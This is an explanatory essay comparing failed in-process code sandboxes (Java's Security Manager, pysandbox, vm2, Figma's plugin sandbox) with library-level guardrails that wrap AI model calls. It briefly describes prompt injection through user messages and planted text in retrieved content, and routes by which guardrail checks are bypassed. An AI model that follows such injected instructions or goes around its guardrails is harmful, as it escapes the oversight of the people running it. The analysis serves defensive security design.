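# Lessons from failed in-process sandboxes for library-level AI guardrails

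## What are in-process sandboxes and library-level guardrails?

An in-process sandbox tries to restrict some of a program's code while that code runs in the same process as the code it must not harm. Browsers used such sandboxes to run small downloaded programs, and applications used them to run plugins, so that a stranger's code could do useful work without reading the owner's files. A library-level guardrail, a more recent invention, runs inside an application and checks the text sent to an artificial intelligence (AI) model, the text that comes back, or the actions that the model requests.

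Programmers have about three decades of experience with in-process sandboxes and only a few years with library-level guardrails. Both put the check in the same running program as the code it is supposed to control, so lessons from the sandboxes may apply to the guardrails.

### Processes, libraries and runtimes

A program on a disk is a file of instructions. When someone starts it, the operating system (such as Windows or Linux) loads the instructions into memory and begins to carry them out. The running program, together with its memory, is a process. A computer runs many processes at once, and the operating system keeps their memory separate. *The Abstraction*, a chapter of the operating systems textbook OSTEP, explains that this separation matters because nobody wants one process to read another's memory or, worse, write to it.

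Most programmers use libraries, which are collections of ready-made code for common jobs such as opening files or fetching web pages. A library normally loads into the process of the program that uses it, where it shares memory and permissions with all the other code. An application may contain hundreds of these libraries, called its dependencies, written by people its author has never met.

A runtime is the software that executes programs written in a particular language, such as Java, Python or JavaScript. It supplies the language's standard library and can impose rules, such as forbidding code to read memory at an arbitrary address. A runtime is a tempting place to build a sandbox because it can enforce such rules and track which piece of code is running, whereas the operating system applies one set of permissions to the whole process.

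Most applications that use an AI model send requests over the internet to a model running on a provider's computers. A model client is the library that packages each request, attaches the secret key that identifies the customer, and unpacks the answer.

### A plugin opens a file

Suppose that a photo editor accepts plugins, and that its user installs one that corrects red eyes in portraits. The plugin runs in the editor's process. The editor's makers want it to read the picture in hand and no other file, so they use a security manager, a runtime component that library code consults before a sensitive operation. Opening a file then goes as follows:

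1. The plugin calls the standard library's function for opening a file and passes it the file's name.
2. Before it touches the disk, the library function calls the security manager and passes on the name and the kind of access, in this case reading.
3. The security manager works out which code made the request and compares the request with a policy, which lists what each piece of code may do.
4. If the policy allows the request, the security manager returns quietly and the library function opens the file.
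5. If the policy does not allow it, the security manager raises an error. The error breaks off the library function before it reaches the disk, and the plugin gets no file.

Java's Security Manager, which the language's maintainers have since disabled, followed this pattern. Its reference page, *Class SecurityManager*, lists "check" methods for files, network connections and other resources. *JEP 486*, Mullan and Buckley's proposal to disable the Security Manager, defines sandboxing as the ability to run some Java code with different permissions from other code.

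The security manager checks a file access only if the library function that opens the file calls it. Nothing places the security manager between the plugin and the disk automatically, so a function written without that call opens the file without any check.

### A wrapper around a model call

A wrapper is code that stands in for another object or function, adds a check and passes the call on. Many guardrails take this form. Say that an online shop runs an assistant that answers customers' questions. Without a guardrail, the shop's program hands the customer's message to the model client and displays whatever comes back. With one, it calls a function along these lines:

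```
function guarded_answer(message):
    if input_check(message) finds a problem:
        return "Sorry, I can't help with that."
    answer = model_client.send(message)
    if output_check(answer) finds a problem:
        return "Sorry, I can't help with that."
    return answer
```

The input check might look for credit card numbers or for attempts to make the model ignore its instructions. It can range from a list of forbidden words to another AI model that classifies the message. If it finds nothing, the client sends the message, and the output check examines the answer before the customer sees it. OpenAI's *Guardrails*, for example, is a drop-in replacement for the company's ordinary client and runs such checks on every call.

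Many applications also let the model act by giving it a list of tools, such as "look up an order" or "issue a refund". The model can respond with a tool call, which is a request to use one of these tools. Ordinary code in the application carries out the request, so a developer can put a wrapper around the refund function too, and have it check the amount before any money moves.

The sketch does not cover what happens when a check breaks, for example because an outside service it relies on does not respond. Somebody has to choose whether the program then fails open, which means it sends the message unchecked, or fails closed, which means it blocks the message and the user gets no answer.

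There is a difference between the two designs in who places the check. The author of the red-eye plugin has no say in whether the library function consults the security manager. The shop's developers do decide whether their program calls `guarded_answer`, and the plain `model_client.send` remains available next to it. (An organisation can instead route its model requests through a gateway, a separate service that does the checking outside the application. A guardrail of that kind is not library-level.)

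### The reference monitor and complete mediation

The standard for judging such a component is older than either design. In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share computers, so it commissioned a study of how to protect a shared computer against one of its own users. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, recommended building on the idea of a reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what that program's user may do.

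The study set three requirements for any mechanism that implements the idea. The mechanism must be tamper-proof, because a check that an attacker can alter offers no security. The system must always invoke it. It must also be small enough to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

The checking mechanism must always run. If a system suspends the check for some programs, Anderson argued, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must also be tamper-proof and small enough to verify. His example was a Honeywell computer on which a hardware register confined each user's program to its own area of memory. The program had to rely on the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with that confinement switched off. Treating the operating system itself as the checking mechanism would not have solved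 the problem, because with its supporting software it came to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles, including complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." The principle applies during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation. It also requires a foolproof way to identify the source of every request, which is difficult when the plugin and the editor share a process, because the operating system attributes their requests to the same process. Finally, it calls for caution about saving time by storing earlier approvals, since a system that does this must update them when permission is withdrawn.

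Complete mediation is hard in practice because a plugin can reach the same file by many routes. It can open the file by name, or call a more convenient function that opens the file on its behalf. *Methods of the Security Manager*, a reference text on Java, notes that many routes through the language's library lead to the same file check, because one component builds another and the inner one calls the check. Mediation is complete only if every route leads to that check.

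Another of Saltzer and Schroeder's eight principles is to list what a system permits and refuse everything else. A mistake in such a list tends to block something legitimate, which somebody soon notices, while a mistake in a list of prohibitions tends to let something through and may go unnoticed for a long time. The wrapper sketched above relies on prohibitions, since it lets through whatever its checks do not flag. A wrapper around a tool can more easily rely on permissions, for example by allowing refunds only up to a fixed sum.

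They saw a violation of the principles as a symptom of possible trouble, not as the breaking of an absolute rule. They thought it called for a careful review of whether the designers had dealt with the trouble or whether it was unimportant.

### Ambient authority

Ambient authority is power that code has because of where it runs, without anyone having granted it for the task. When a user starts the photo editor, the operating system gives the new process the user's own permissions. To open a holiday picture, the editor passes the operating system a file name, and the operating system checks whether the user may read that file. The editor could open the user's tax return the same way, although nobody who crops a photograph means to give the editor access to a tax return.

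*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defines ambient authority as authority "that is exercised, but not selected, by its user". It compares this to a world of doors without keys, where a door opens by itself when a worthy person walks up. On Unix systems, for example, a program opens a file by name without choosing a credential to present, and the request succeeds or fails.

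Their preferred alternative is the object capability, an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and grants the right to use it. An editor built this way would start with no access to the user's files. When the user picked a picture, the editor would receive a reference to that one file and would have no way to request the tax return. Miller and colleagues argue that this also helps against the "confused deputy", a program that holds authority from more than one source and that someone tricks into misusing it.

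A plugin that loads into an ordinary editor's process can initially do everything the editor can do. The security manager therefore has to find and block every power the plugin should not have.

### Three failures and five sources of trouble

Sandboxes and guardrails can be compared on three kinds of failure. The first is incomplete mediation, in which some operations bypass the checks, as when a library function omits a required call to the security manager or a request reaches the model without passing through the wrapper. The second is ambient authority, in which code that should have few powers can use those of the whole process, which may include the secret key for the model or access to the guardrail's own settings. The third is maintenance burden, the work of keeping the checks complete and correct as the surrounding software changes. *JEP 411* (Mullan, 2021), an earlier proposal about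 Java, called the Security Manager "an ongoing maintenance burden" because developers had to evaluate every new feature of Java's libraries against it. Guardrails face a similar burden as model clients gain features and applications gain tools.

The three make one another worse. A route around the check does more damage when it gives access to more power, and maintainers who cannot keep up are more likely to leave routes unchecked.

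How much any of this matters for a guardrail depends on where the trouble starts. There are five possibilities to keep apart:

- Hostile text from a user. A customer types a message that is meant to make the shop's assistant ignore its instructions. The attacker controls words and nothing else.
- Hostile text in retrieved content. The assistant reads a web page or an email in the course of its work, and somebody has planted instructions in it. The user is innocent and may never see the text.
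- Code that a model writes and the application runs. An assistant might answer a question about sales figures by writing a short program, which the application then executes. If it executes the program in its own process, that code sits alongside the guardrail.
- A developer who calls the model without the wrapper. This is usually an oversight, by a colleague who is in a hurry or has never heard of the wrapper.
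- A compromised software dependency. An attacker tampers with one of the application's libraries, and the altered code loads with all the others.

In-process sandboxes had to contain hostile code, whereas the first two items on this list concern hostile text. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, drew a comparable line between users who could only submit queries and users who could write programs. He thought a query system could be secure on the machines of his day if the checking mechanism covered every reference to the database and users could do nothing except query. He considered the commercial systems of the time inadequate for general programming. He also warned that taking programming away from a malicious user reduces the threat without eliminating it, because the user can still probe the system with nonsensical parameters and unexpected interruptions.

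The study also describes the threat of a "trap door", a hidden way round the controls that someone plants while building or maintaining the software and that a user can later activate. A compromised dependency is much the same problem. Hostile text fits the old scheme less well. Someone who messages the shop's assistant looks like a user submitting a query, but if the model can issue refunds, the message may trigger an action that no query system would have offered.

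Anderson's scheme concerned malicious users, so it does not cover the developer who skips the wrapper. Saltzer and Schroeder considered mechanisms against honest error but deliberately excluded them from their definition of protection. They wrote that such mechanisms are often essential, but that one a user can deliberately bypass has little value against a systematic attack.

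## How did Java's Security Manager work, and how was it bypassed?

Sun Microsystems released Java and a web browser, HotJava, in mid-1995. Netscape soon built Java into version 2.0 of Navigator, then the leading browser. Both browsers could run applets, small Java programs that came with a web page and ran inside the browser, often without the visitor noticing. The Security Manager was one of several defences against hostile applets. *HotJava(tm)*, the browser's early security documentation, described "layers of interlocking facilities", beginning with the language and its compiler.

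Speed was one reason to keep applets in the browser's process. *Extensible Security Architectures for Java* (Wallach, Balfanz and colleagues, 1997) timed a call between two software components on a PC. It took 0.2 microseconds when both ran in one process and 230 microseconds when they ran in separate ones. The Java programs measured in the paper passed between more trusted and less trusted code roughly 30,000 times per second of processor time. The paper estimated that, at that rate, separate processes would make the programs seven to nine times slower. The estimate is rough, since it combines measurements from different machines, and it assumes that nobody would rewrite the programs to call between processes less often.

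### From the applet sandbox to permissions for each codebase

Java 1.0 trusted all code from the user's disk and no code from the network. An applet could not access files and could open network connections only to the computer it came from. Mullan points out that the library was then small, with only eight `java.*` packages. Its programmers could realistically add a call to the security manager wherever an operation needed one.

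The security manager used the call stack to determine whether an applet had caused a request. The call stack is the runtime's record of the functions in progress and what called each one. Each entry, called a frame, identifies the class (a unit of Java code) that is running, and each class has a reference to its class loader, the component that loaded it into the process. If any frame belonged to a class from the network, the security manager applied the strict policy.

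This was awkward for HotJava, which was itself written in Java. The browser sometimes had good reason to open a file or a connection while serving an applet, and the low-level code could not easily distinguish this from the applet doing so directly. In Java 1.0 and 1.1, Sun's programmers worked around the problem by hard-coding the number of stack frames they expected between the applet and the file operation. *Implementing Protection Domains in the Java Development Kit 1.2*, by Sun engineers Gong and Schemers, describes the replacement and calls the old approach fragile, because a programmer often had to know the caller's caller as well, and so on up the stack.

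The policy was also too coarse. Java 1.1 let publishers sign applets digitally, and an applet with a recognised signature got the same access as local code. The library was growing quickly, so this access came to include databases and much else.

Java 1.2 replaced the two categories with a policy that granted specific permissions to code based on the address it came from and the keys that had signed it. In one of Gong and Schemers' examples, applets from a particular web directory may read and write files in the computer's temporary folder and connect to machines at sun.com. Any other sensitive operation needs a further grant. The runtime attached each set of permissions to a "protection domain", and every class belonged to exactly one domain. The library's own code belonged to a system domain that had every permission.

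### Stack inspection

Under the new design, the security manager allowed an operation only if the code in every frame on the stack had permission for it. This procedure is called stack inspection. Suppose that the frames are numbered from 1, the oldest, to n, the newest, and that P(i) is the set of permissions held by the code in frame i. The permissions in force are then the intersection of all these sets, meaning the permissions that appear in every one of them:

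```
P(1) ∩ P(2) ∩ ... ∩ P(n)
```

An applet therefore gains no permissions by calling the fully privileged library, because its own small set stays in the intersection. It also gains none when the library calls it, for example to report a button click. Wallach and colleagues call the danger in the second case a "luring attack", in which someone tricks privileged code into calling untrusted code that then uses the privileges. A new thread, a separate line of execution in the same process, inherits the stack history of the code that started it, so an applet can't escape its limits by starting one.

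A pure intersection would prevent the library from doing much of its work, so the designers added an exception. Code can assert its own privilege, which tells the runtime to ignore the permissions of its callers. If frame k is the newest frame to have done so, the permissions in force become:

```
P(k) ∩ P(k+1) ∩ ... ∩ P(n)
```

The permissions of the asserting code still count, and so do those of any code that it calls. In practice the runtime does not compute the sets. When a library function requests a check, it walks the stack:

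1. It starts at the newest frame.
2. If the code in that frame lacks the permission, it refuses the operation.
3. If the code has the permission and has asserted its privilege, it allows the operation and stops.
4. Otherwise it moves to the next older frame and repeats the test. If no frames remain, including inherited ones, it allows the operation.

Netscape and Microsoft built similar schemes into version 4.0 of their browsers, but if the walk reached the end of the stack without finding an assertion, Netscape's browser refused the operation and Microsoft's allowed it. Wallach and colleagues thought that Netscape's choice followed the principle of least privilege, under which code has only the powers it needs, and that Microsoft's was probably easier for developers. Java 1.2 allowed the operation, as Microsoft's browser did.

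### An application looks up the local time

Mullan and Buckley give an example of why the library needs the exception. An application that has no permission to read files calls the library function for the current local time. To answer, the library has to read Java's time-zone database, which is a file. In simplified form, the stack looks like this when the security manager runs its check:

| Frame | Code | May it read the time-zone file? |
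|---|---|---|
| 3 (newest) | The library's file-reading code | Yes |
| 2 | The library's time code | Yes |
| 1 (oldest) | The application | No |

The intersection of the three sets does not include permission to read the file, so the request for the time would fail. The time code therefore asserts its privilege in frame 2. The inspection now covers only frames 3 and 2, which both have the permission, and the read succeeds. The application gets the time without gaining access to the file system.

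Mullan and Buckley counted over 1,000 methods (functions that belong to a class) that had to check for permission and over 1,200 that had to raise their privileges in this way.

If a developer forgets an assertion, a legitimate program stops working and somebody complains. Gong and Schemers saw this during the development of Java 1.2, when features broke under the stricter rules and developers had to look more closely at their code. A forgotten check or an unnecessary assertion may go unnoticed, because everything continues to work.

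The assertions were also broader than necessary. In the design that Gong and Schemers described, an assertion switched on every permission of the code's domain. The time code needed to read one file, but its callers' limits did not apply to any operation while its assertion lasted. As future refinements, they suggested letting code assert only some of its permissions and having Sun divide the system domain so that, for instance, networking code had no rights over files.

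### The confused deputy

The assertion in the time code is safe because the application cannot choose which file the library reads. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gives a "nearly true" account of what can happen when a caller can choose the file. The events took place about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's customers used a compiler that collected statistics in a file in its own directory, so the staff gave it the right to write files there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. The compiler also let users name a file to receive debugging output. A user who had learned the name of the billing file gave it as the destination, and the compiler overwrote the bills. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had the right to write in that directory.

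Hardy could not find a faulty line of code. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until the staff gave the compiler its extra right. To notice the problem, they would have had to check every case where the compiler wrote a file. The compiler had authority from both the user and its own licence, but could not specify which applied to which file. Tymshare added a system call for switching between the two, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy concluded that object capabilities were the solution.

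Stack inspection prevents this kind of accident by default. If the compiler were part of Java's library and a program without permission to write the billing file called it, the intersection of their permissions would not include that permission, and the write would fail. An assertion removes that protection. The programmer who adds one is vouching that no caller can use the privileged operation to do harm. If a caller can influence the operation more than the programmer expected, the library becomes a confused deputy. Java's maintainers had to get this judgement right in more than 1,200 methods and review it whenever one of them changed.

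### What researchers found in the first browsers

In *Java Security* (1996), Dean, Felten and Wallach examined a pre-release version of HotJava and Navigator 2.0, before Java 1.2 introduced permissions. They compared the Security Manager with the three requirements for a reference monitor and found it weak on all of them.

The Security Manager did not always run, because some library code failed to call it. HotJava, for example, had no check on the function that accepts incoming network connections. The Security Manager was also not tamper-proof. An early version kept some of its state in a variable that other code could modify. Sun fixed this, but researchers then found a flaw in the runtime that let an applet change almost any variable in the system. No one could verify the Security Manager, because Java had no formal definition to base a proof on. The code that security depended on was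 also large and scattered across the runtime, the library and, in HotJava's case, the browser.

Some of their findings concerned checks that ran but returned the wrong result. For instance, the rule that an applet may connect only to the computer it was loaded from was sound, but the code that enforced it relied on information that an attacker could supply.

They concluded that Java "cannot easily be made secure" in its current form and needed significant redesign. They expected similar results from competing systems under the same scrutiny.

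Wallach and colleagues, including all three of these researchers, later compared stack inspection with a capability system and with a scheme that hides sensitive classes from an applet or substitutes safer ones. Stack inspection confined privileges well, because a program cannot hand an assertion to another program or steal one, and the assertion expires when the method that made it finishes. But a class remained unprotected, as before, unless someone had modified it to request a check. They judged that stack inspection had "reasonable security properties" but that "its complexity is troubling", and recommended combining elements of all three designs.

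### What recurred in ten years of exploits

The best evidence on how attackers defeated the later design comes from *An In-Depth Study of More Than Ten Years of Java Exploitation*, by Holzinger, Triller and colleagues (2016). They collected 87 exploits, which are programs that use one or more flaws to break a system's security, from public sources. They removed those that did not work when tested and merged duplicates, then reduced the remaining 61 to their essential code and broke them down into steps. Of these, 56 bypassed the sandbox completely, three disclosed information and two made the system unusable.

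They identified nine recurring weaknesses. An exploit could use several, so the counts add up to more than 61.

| Weakness | What went wrong | Exploits (of 61) |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised use of restricted classes | Untrusted code used internal parts of the library | 32 |
| Loading of arbitrary classes | Untrusted code loaded classes that should have been out of its reach | 31 |
| Unauthorised definition of privileged classes | Attackers added code of their own that had full permissions | 31 |
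| Reflective access | Features for inspecting running code exposed private data and methods | 28 |
| Confused deputies | Trusted code made a call on behalf of untrusted code | 22 |
| Caller sensitivity | A method decided what to allow by looking only at its immediate caller | 22 |
| Method handles | A newer feature for referring to methods exposed private ones | 21 |
| Serialization and type confusion | The runtime rebuilt a stored object in an unsafe state, or mistook one kind of object for another | 9 |
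| Privileged code execution | An attacker's chosen operation ran so that it passed every permission check | 7 |

The sample consists of published exploits, and 52 of the original 87 came from a single research firm. The table therefore shows which weaknesses were useful to exploit writers, not how common each flaw was in Java or how often criminals used it. Fraunhofer IEM, one of the institutes behind the study, said Java was criminals' number one means of attack in 2013 and 2014.

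Only four exploits abused code that explicitly asserted its privilege, although about 1,200 methods did so, and all four depended on flaws specific to IBM's version of Java. More than 20 abused confused deputies that had not asserted any privilege. These exploits relied on caller-sensitive methods, which in some cases skip the full permission check if their immediate caller is trusted. An attacker who could route such a call through a trusted class could avoid the full check, even though the attacker's own code was still on the stack. Holzinger and colleagues took this as a sign that explicit assertions are easier to control than implicit ones, but they wanted more thorough studies before drawing a firm conclusion.

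So the weak point was often a place where the library did not fully apply stack inspection. Restricted classes are another example. Untrusted code was not supposed to obtain these internal classes, but once it had one, it could use it without further checks. In 22 exploits, attackers used restricted classes to give their own code full permissions. The number of packages that the maintainers had to restrict rose from four in the first release of Java 7 to 47 in a 2016 version of Java 8.

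Stack inspection was also limited because it considered only code still on the stack and ignored code that had set up an operation and then finished. Three exploits used this gap so that the inspection found only trusted frames. Holzinger and colleagues mention a proposal by Abadi and Fournet to also consider code that has already finished.

### Design flaws and ordinary bugs

The Java virtual machine, which runs Java programs, enforces the language's basic rules, such as the rule that one class cannot alter another's private data. The Security Manager depended on those rules because it was a Java object in the same memory as the code it controlled. If a bug in the virtual machine let untrusted code break the rules, that code could switch the Security Manager off, even if its permission checks were perfect. The flaw that gave applets access to almost any variable in 1996 was of this type,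 because the virtual machine accepted compiled code that the language prohibited.

Bugs like this make up a small part of the later record. Type confusion, where the runtime treats an object as the wrong type, appears in only four of the 61 exploits. Most of the weaknesses in the table concern the library and how it determined which code to trust.

Defenders of the design could reasonably reply that many of the bypasses were ordinary bugs. *Java Security* reports that Sun and Netscape had already patched many of the flaws it describes. An earlier report, *Security Flaws in the HotJava Web Browser*, said that some attacks succeeded because of missing checks that "can be easily fixed", while others reflected a tension between what web authors wanted to do and what users needed for their safety. Gong and Schemers argued that taking the intersection of permissions makes a programming error less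 likely to be exploitable, if developers use assertions sparingly. Separate processes would not have ruled out mistakes in trusted code either. Wallach and colleagues observed that almost all the security flaws found in Unix were in trusted services, such as the mail program, and very few were in hardware memory protection.

The exploit study partly supports this view. Of the 61 exploits, 28 needed only one step, and Holzinger and colleagues attributed such attacks to individual implementation errors that were too varied for any one remedy. But 23 of those 28 bypassed the sandbox completely. The sandbox's design meant that one bug among thousands of security-relevant methods could be enough to defeat all of it.

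The other 33 exploits combined several steps, and a design change could have stopped many of them. Holzinger and colleagues calculated that modifying or replacing a few caller-sensitive methods would have stopped 22 of the 61 exploits. Vendors often closed only the reported hole and left the underlying problem in place, so attackers could substitute a similar flaw. One exploit written for a 2013 version of Java 7 still worked, with minor changes, on a 2016 version of Java 8.

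The deeper repairs were difficult because removing the caller-sensitive methods at once would have broken existing programs. Holzinger and colleagues also saw no way to fix the problems with reflective access without a redesign that would break those programs.

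## Why did sandboxes written inside Python and JavaScript fail?

Java's designers controlled both the virtual machine and the library, so they could place a check in front of each sensitive operation. The programmers who tried to confine untrusted code in Python and JavaScript mostly lacked that control. The standard functions for opening files or starting other programs did not call a security manager, and an outsider could not easily change that. These programmers instead built sandboxes to keep untrusted code from getting access to those functions.

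### How one object leads to the rest of a program

A running program keeps its data and functions in memory as objects, and many objects hold references to others. In a photo editor, a picture object refers to its class, the class refers to the functions that work on pictures, and those functions refer to the module that contains them. The module may well include a function for opening files. If a chain of references like this leads from one object to another, the second is reachable from the first.

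In many languages, untrusted code could not follow a chain of references far, because it cannot see most of them. But Python and JavaScript have extensive introspection, which lets a running program examine itself. Debuggers and testing tools depend on it. Code can look up an object's type, trace where a function came from, or read an error's record to see which functions were running.

Let S be the set of objects that the application hands to the sandboxed code, R(S) everything reachable from them, and D the objects that can do harm, such as the function for opening files. The sandbox holds only if no object belongs to both R(S) and D:

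```
R(S) ∩ D = ∅
```

A list of forbidden names removes some references, but it works only if it breaks every chain of references from S to D, because an attacker needs only one. The chains also change whenever the language gains a feature or the application passes in a new kind of object.

Ambient authority makes the end of the chain valuable. Python's function for opening files doesn't check which code called it, whereas a Java applet that obtained the equivalent library function normally still had to pass the security manager's check.

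The design company Figma ran into this problem when it added plugins to its browser-based editor. Figma's *How to build a plugin system on the web* starts from an imaginary language that can only do arithmetic, which would be safe to run whoever wrote the code. JavaScript becomes dangerous through the functions that the browser supplies, which programs find by global names. Even if those names are hidden, ordinary values still lead back to global objects, and Figma's engineers thought it would be very hard to find every such leak.

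Even a separate interpreter can have this weakness. SCI, an interpreter for the language Clojure, lets an application choose which functions a script may use, and by default a script can't read or write files. Borkent, who maintains SCI, withdrew the assurance that these limits hold for versions that run on JavaScript in *SCI sandboxing on JS host considered unsafe*. A few standard functions, all enabled by default, could read any property of a JavaScript value, and a script could use them to run any code. Borkent learned of the problem through a report about a diagram tool that uses SCI.

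### Python: rexec, Bastion and pysandbox

Python once included two modules for confining code. The first, rexec, ran code with a reduced set of built-in functions. The second, Bastion, wrapped an object so that only chosen methods were visible. Python 2.2 then introduced a new kind of class that gave confined code new ways to escape, and nobody took on the work of fixing them. The maintainers disabled both modules in version 2.3, released in 2003, and later removed them.

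Victor Stinner, a Python developer, made the best-documented later attempt, pysandbox. After three years of work, he told Python's other developers in *The pysandbox project is broken* (Stinner, 2013) that the project was "broken by design". Several of them had already said so, but he was not convinced until he experienced it himself.

In 2010 a developer called Tav published a sandbox that hid sensitive attributes from untrusted code, and challenged Python's core developers to break it. It was soon broken, but Stinner still thought the idea promising. He added more protections and released pysandbox 1.0 that June. A chat bot on a French Python channel used pysandbox to run whatever code people sent, and most of those people were trying to escape the sandbox.

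The first escape came three months later. Sandboxed code could alter the table in which Python looks up its built-in functions, and so tamper with the ones the sandbox itself used. Stinner wanted to replace the table with a protected type, but CPython, the standard implementation of Python, required an ordinary dictionary there. He instead blocked the common operations that change a dictionary. Just after this fix, someone found another operation with the same effect, and Stinner blocked that too.

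New vulnerabilities followed seven months later. Stinner removed the sandbox's time limit, which did not work on heavy computations in the parts of Python written in C. One new restriction only kept sandboxed code away from a known bug that crashed Python, and Stinner then had to lift the restriction for Python 2.5 because of a different bug.

A few weeks before the announcement, participants in a security challenge found two flaws in pysandbox in less than a day. In one, an error message quoted a line from a file that the sandboxed code was not allowed to read. In the other, sandboxed code could use the record of an error to reach the trusted code and its variables. Stinner fixed both, but he took the first as proof that a sandbox could not work inside CPython, because pysandbox had blocked the functions for opening files and an apparently unrelated function had still given access to one.

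Stinner also objected that the sandbox was secure only if the whole core of Python was correct, and two of the core's directories alone held more than 126,000 lines of C. That was too much code to meet Anderson's third requirement for a reference monitor, that it be small enough to verify.

The protections also made the sandbox nearly useless. Sandboxed code could not delete an entry from a dictionary, one of the most basic operations in the language, and the application could not pass it arbitrary objects. Nobody could switch off an individual restriction, because the sandbox depended on all of them. Several companies had asked about using pysandbox on their websites, but Stinner judged it impractical for anything more complex than a small sum.

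Stinner had begun to move the untrusted code into a separate process, partly so that a crash would not take down the whole application. In the end, he advised putting the entire Python process inside an external sandbox. One option was seccomp, a Linux feature that limits what a process can request from the operating system. The sandbox of PyPy, an alternative implementation of Python, had a similar design. Coghlan (2013), in *The pysandbox project is broken*, replied that a separate process with the operating system's own restrictions had long been the developers' standard answer.

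Participants in a later forum discussion, *Extending subinterpreters with sandboxing capabilities*, disagreed about whether Python can be sandboxed from within. One argued that the known escapes were implementation errors and that nobody had shown an unsolvable problem. Another said that a sandbox for Python is feasible, but that CPython cannot confine code from within because of how it works and how much introspection it offers. A third thought that a secure version would need a massive rewrite and might no longer be recognisable as Python. The first participant was right that most individual holes had a fix, but in pysandbox the fixes removed parts of the language and did not stop the next escape.

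### vm2 and the wrapped object

Node.js runs JavaScript outside the browser, often on servers. Its popular sandbox library vm2 did more than block a list of forbidden names. It used proxies, which are JavaScript objects that stand in for other objects and run a function whenever code reads, changes or calls them. If sandboxed code reads a property of one of the application's objects, the proxy intercepts the read and returns another proxy for the result. Arguments, return values and errors also need proxies. vm2 aimed to mediate everything that crosses the boundary between the sandbox and the application, but a single application object that crosses without its proxy can be enough for an escape.

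Patrik Simek started vm2 around 2014 to run untrusted code with the speed of a single process. In May 2023, SeungHyun Lee of KAIST Hacking Lab reported an escape that the maintainers could not fix. XmiliaH, one of the maintainers, wrote in *Discontinued*, the discussion page where they announced the project's end, that a fix would require "changing the whole sandboxing strategy". Simek blamed the growing complexity of Node.js and said that the problem went beyond one isolated flaw.

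Users asked why so many holes had appeared after years of work. XmiliaH replied that most of the new ones arose because Node.js intercepted calls that native code should have handled, and guessed that nobody on the project had looked into those cases before. XmiliaH would have loved to study all the details of Node.js and its JavaScript engine, "but I only have so much time". According to Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium's *Warning*, the announcement came on 11 July 2023 and ruled out further patches.

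The vm2 project nevertheless returned in late 2025, according to The CyberSec Guru's *Security Alert*. By January 2026 it needed an update to close another critical escape, heise's *JavaScript Sandbox vm2* reported. In May The Hacker News listed a dozen more critical flaws, all rated at least 9.1 on a ten-point severity scale. XmiliaH had found five of them.

One of the twelve bypassed the fix for an escape that became public when the project closed in 2023. In June the vulnerability database OSV recorded a bypass of the fix for the other escape from the summer of 2023 (*CVE-2026-47137*, 2026). That fix checked for one particular setting, but an attacker could get the same result when the application left the setting out.

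Other flaws came with new features. One of the May escapes used a recent addition to JavaScript's error types. Another, described in GitLab's *CVE-2026-26956* (2026), affected only Node.js 25 and involved WebAssembly, a compact binary format for programs that run alongside JavaScript. OSV's *CVE-2026-47210* (2026) describes a June escape through a newer WebAssembly feature. None of these escapes required a mistake in an application that used vm2. Changes to the language or the runtime had altered which objects sandboxed code could reach.

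Reports continued in late September, when OffSeq (2026), a threat-intelligence service, described a critical flaw in the code that decides which outside modules a script may load. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/Vm2 package* has more than 40 entries for 2026. Some describe data leaks or crashes instead of full escapes, and some involve flaws that work only if the application has allowed a risky module. At least eight describe ways around an earlier fix.

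Several entries show how lists of forbidden modules fail. vm2's list of dangerous modules omitted the one that starts other programs. In another case, an application could forbid the module for handling files, but a second module with much the same functions remained available. Other entries involve modules that the application had deliberately allowed. vm2 prevented scripts from modifying such a module, but the module's functions still ran with the authority of the whole process. A script could use one of them to change which security certificates the rest of the program trusted.

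The count partly reflects how hard people have looked, so it does not prove that vm2 became weaker in 2026. In vm2's documentation, its maintainers say that they expect more bypasses and that the library should not be anyone's only defence. They strongly recommend stronger isolation for code from completely untrusted sources, but still consider vm2 suitable for plugins by vetted authors if the application adds other layers of security. Snyk put vm2's downloads at about 1.5 million a week.

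### Figma replaces its plugin sandbox

Figma's engineers first tried to avoid the problem by putting each plugin in an iframe, a browser element that normally embeds one website in another and keeps the two apart. The plugin could communicate with the editor only through messages, so it worked on a copy of the user's document. Copying and sending one very large Microsoft file took 14 seconds. Plugin authors, many of them designers, also had to write code that waits for replies, which early testers found difficult. After about a month of work, Figma decided that plugins had to run alongside the editor's own code.

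That left two candidates. One was a small JavaScript interpreter that Figma had compiled to WebAssembly, so that plugins would run in an interpreter inside the browser's interpreter. The other was the Realms shim, a library from the company Agoric that gave plugins their own copies of JavaScript's standard objects and used a proxy to control which global names they could see. Plugins in the shim ran at full speed, and the browser's debugging tools worked on them. Figma chose the shim for these reasons and because it listed what it permitted instead of what it prohibited.

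Figma's engineers knew that the shim alone was not enough, because useful plugins need functions from the editor. If the editor had created even a simple logging function outside the sandbox and passed it in, a plugin could have escaped by following the function's references. The engineers had to create such functions inside the sandbox and test that they were safe.

Somebody published an escape from the shim on 14 September 2019, soon after the plugins launched. Figma's *An update on plugin security* (2019) reports that the company stopped approving new plugins that day and began work on a replacement two days later. On 25 September it moved all plugins to QuickJS, another JavaScript interpreter compiled to WebAssembly. It could switch quickly because it had kept the interpreter approach as a backup. An audit of the published plugins found no sign that anyone had used the flaws.

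Agoric had already fixed the bugs, so Figma could have kept the shim, but it left because the bugs shared a cause. The same JavaScript engine handled objects from inside and outside the sandbox, so the shim could mistake one for the other. Figma moved to QuickJS, whose objects have such a different form that this confusion is impossible. Some plugins ran slower as a result, and Figma left open a return to the Realms design once it had matured.

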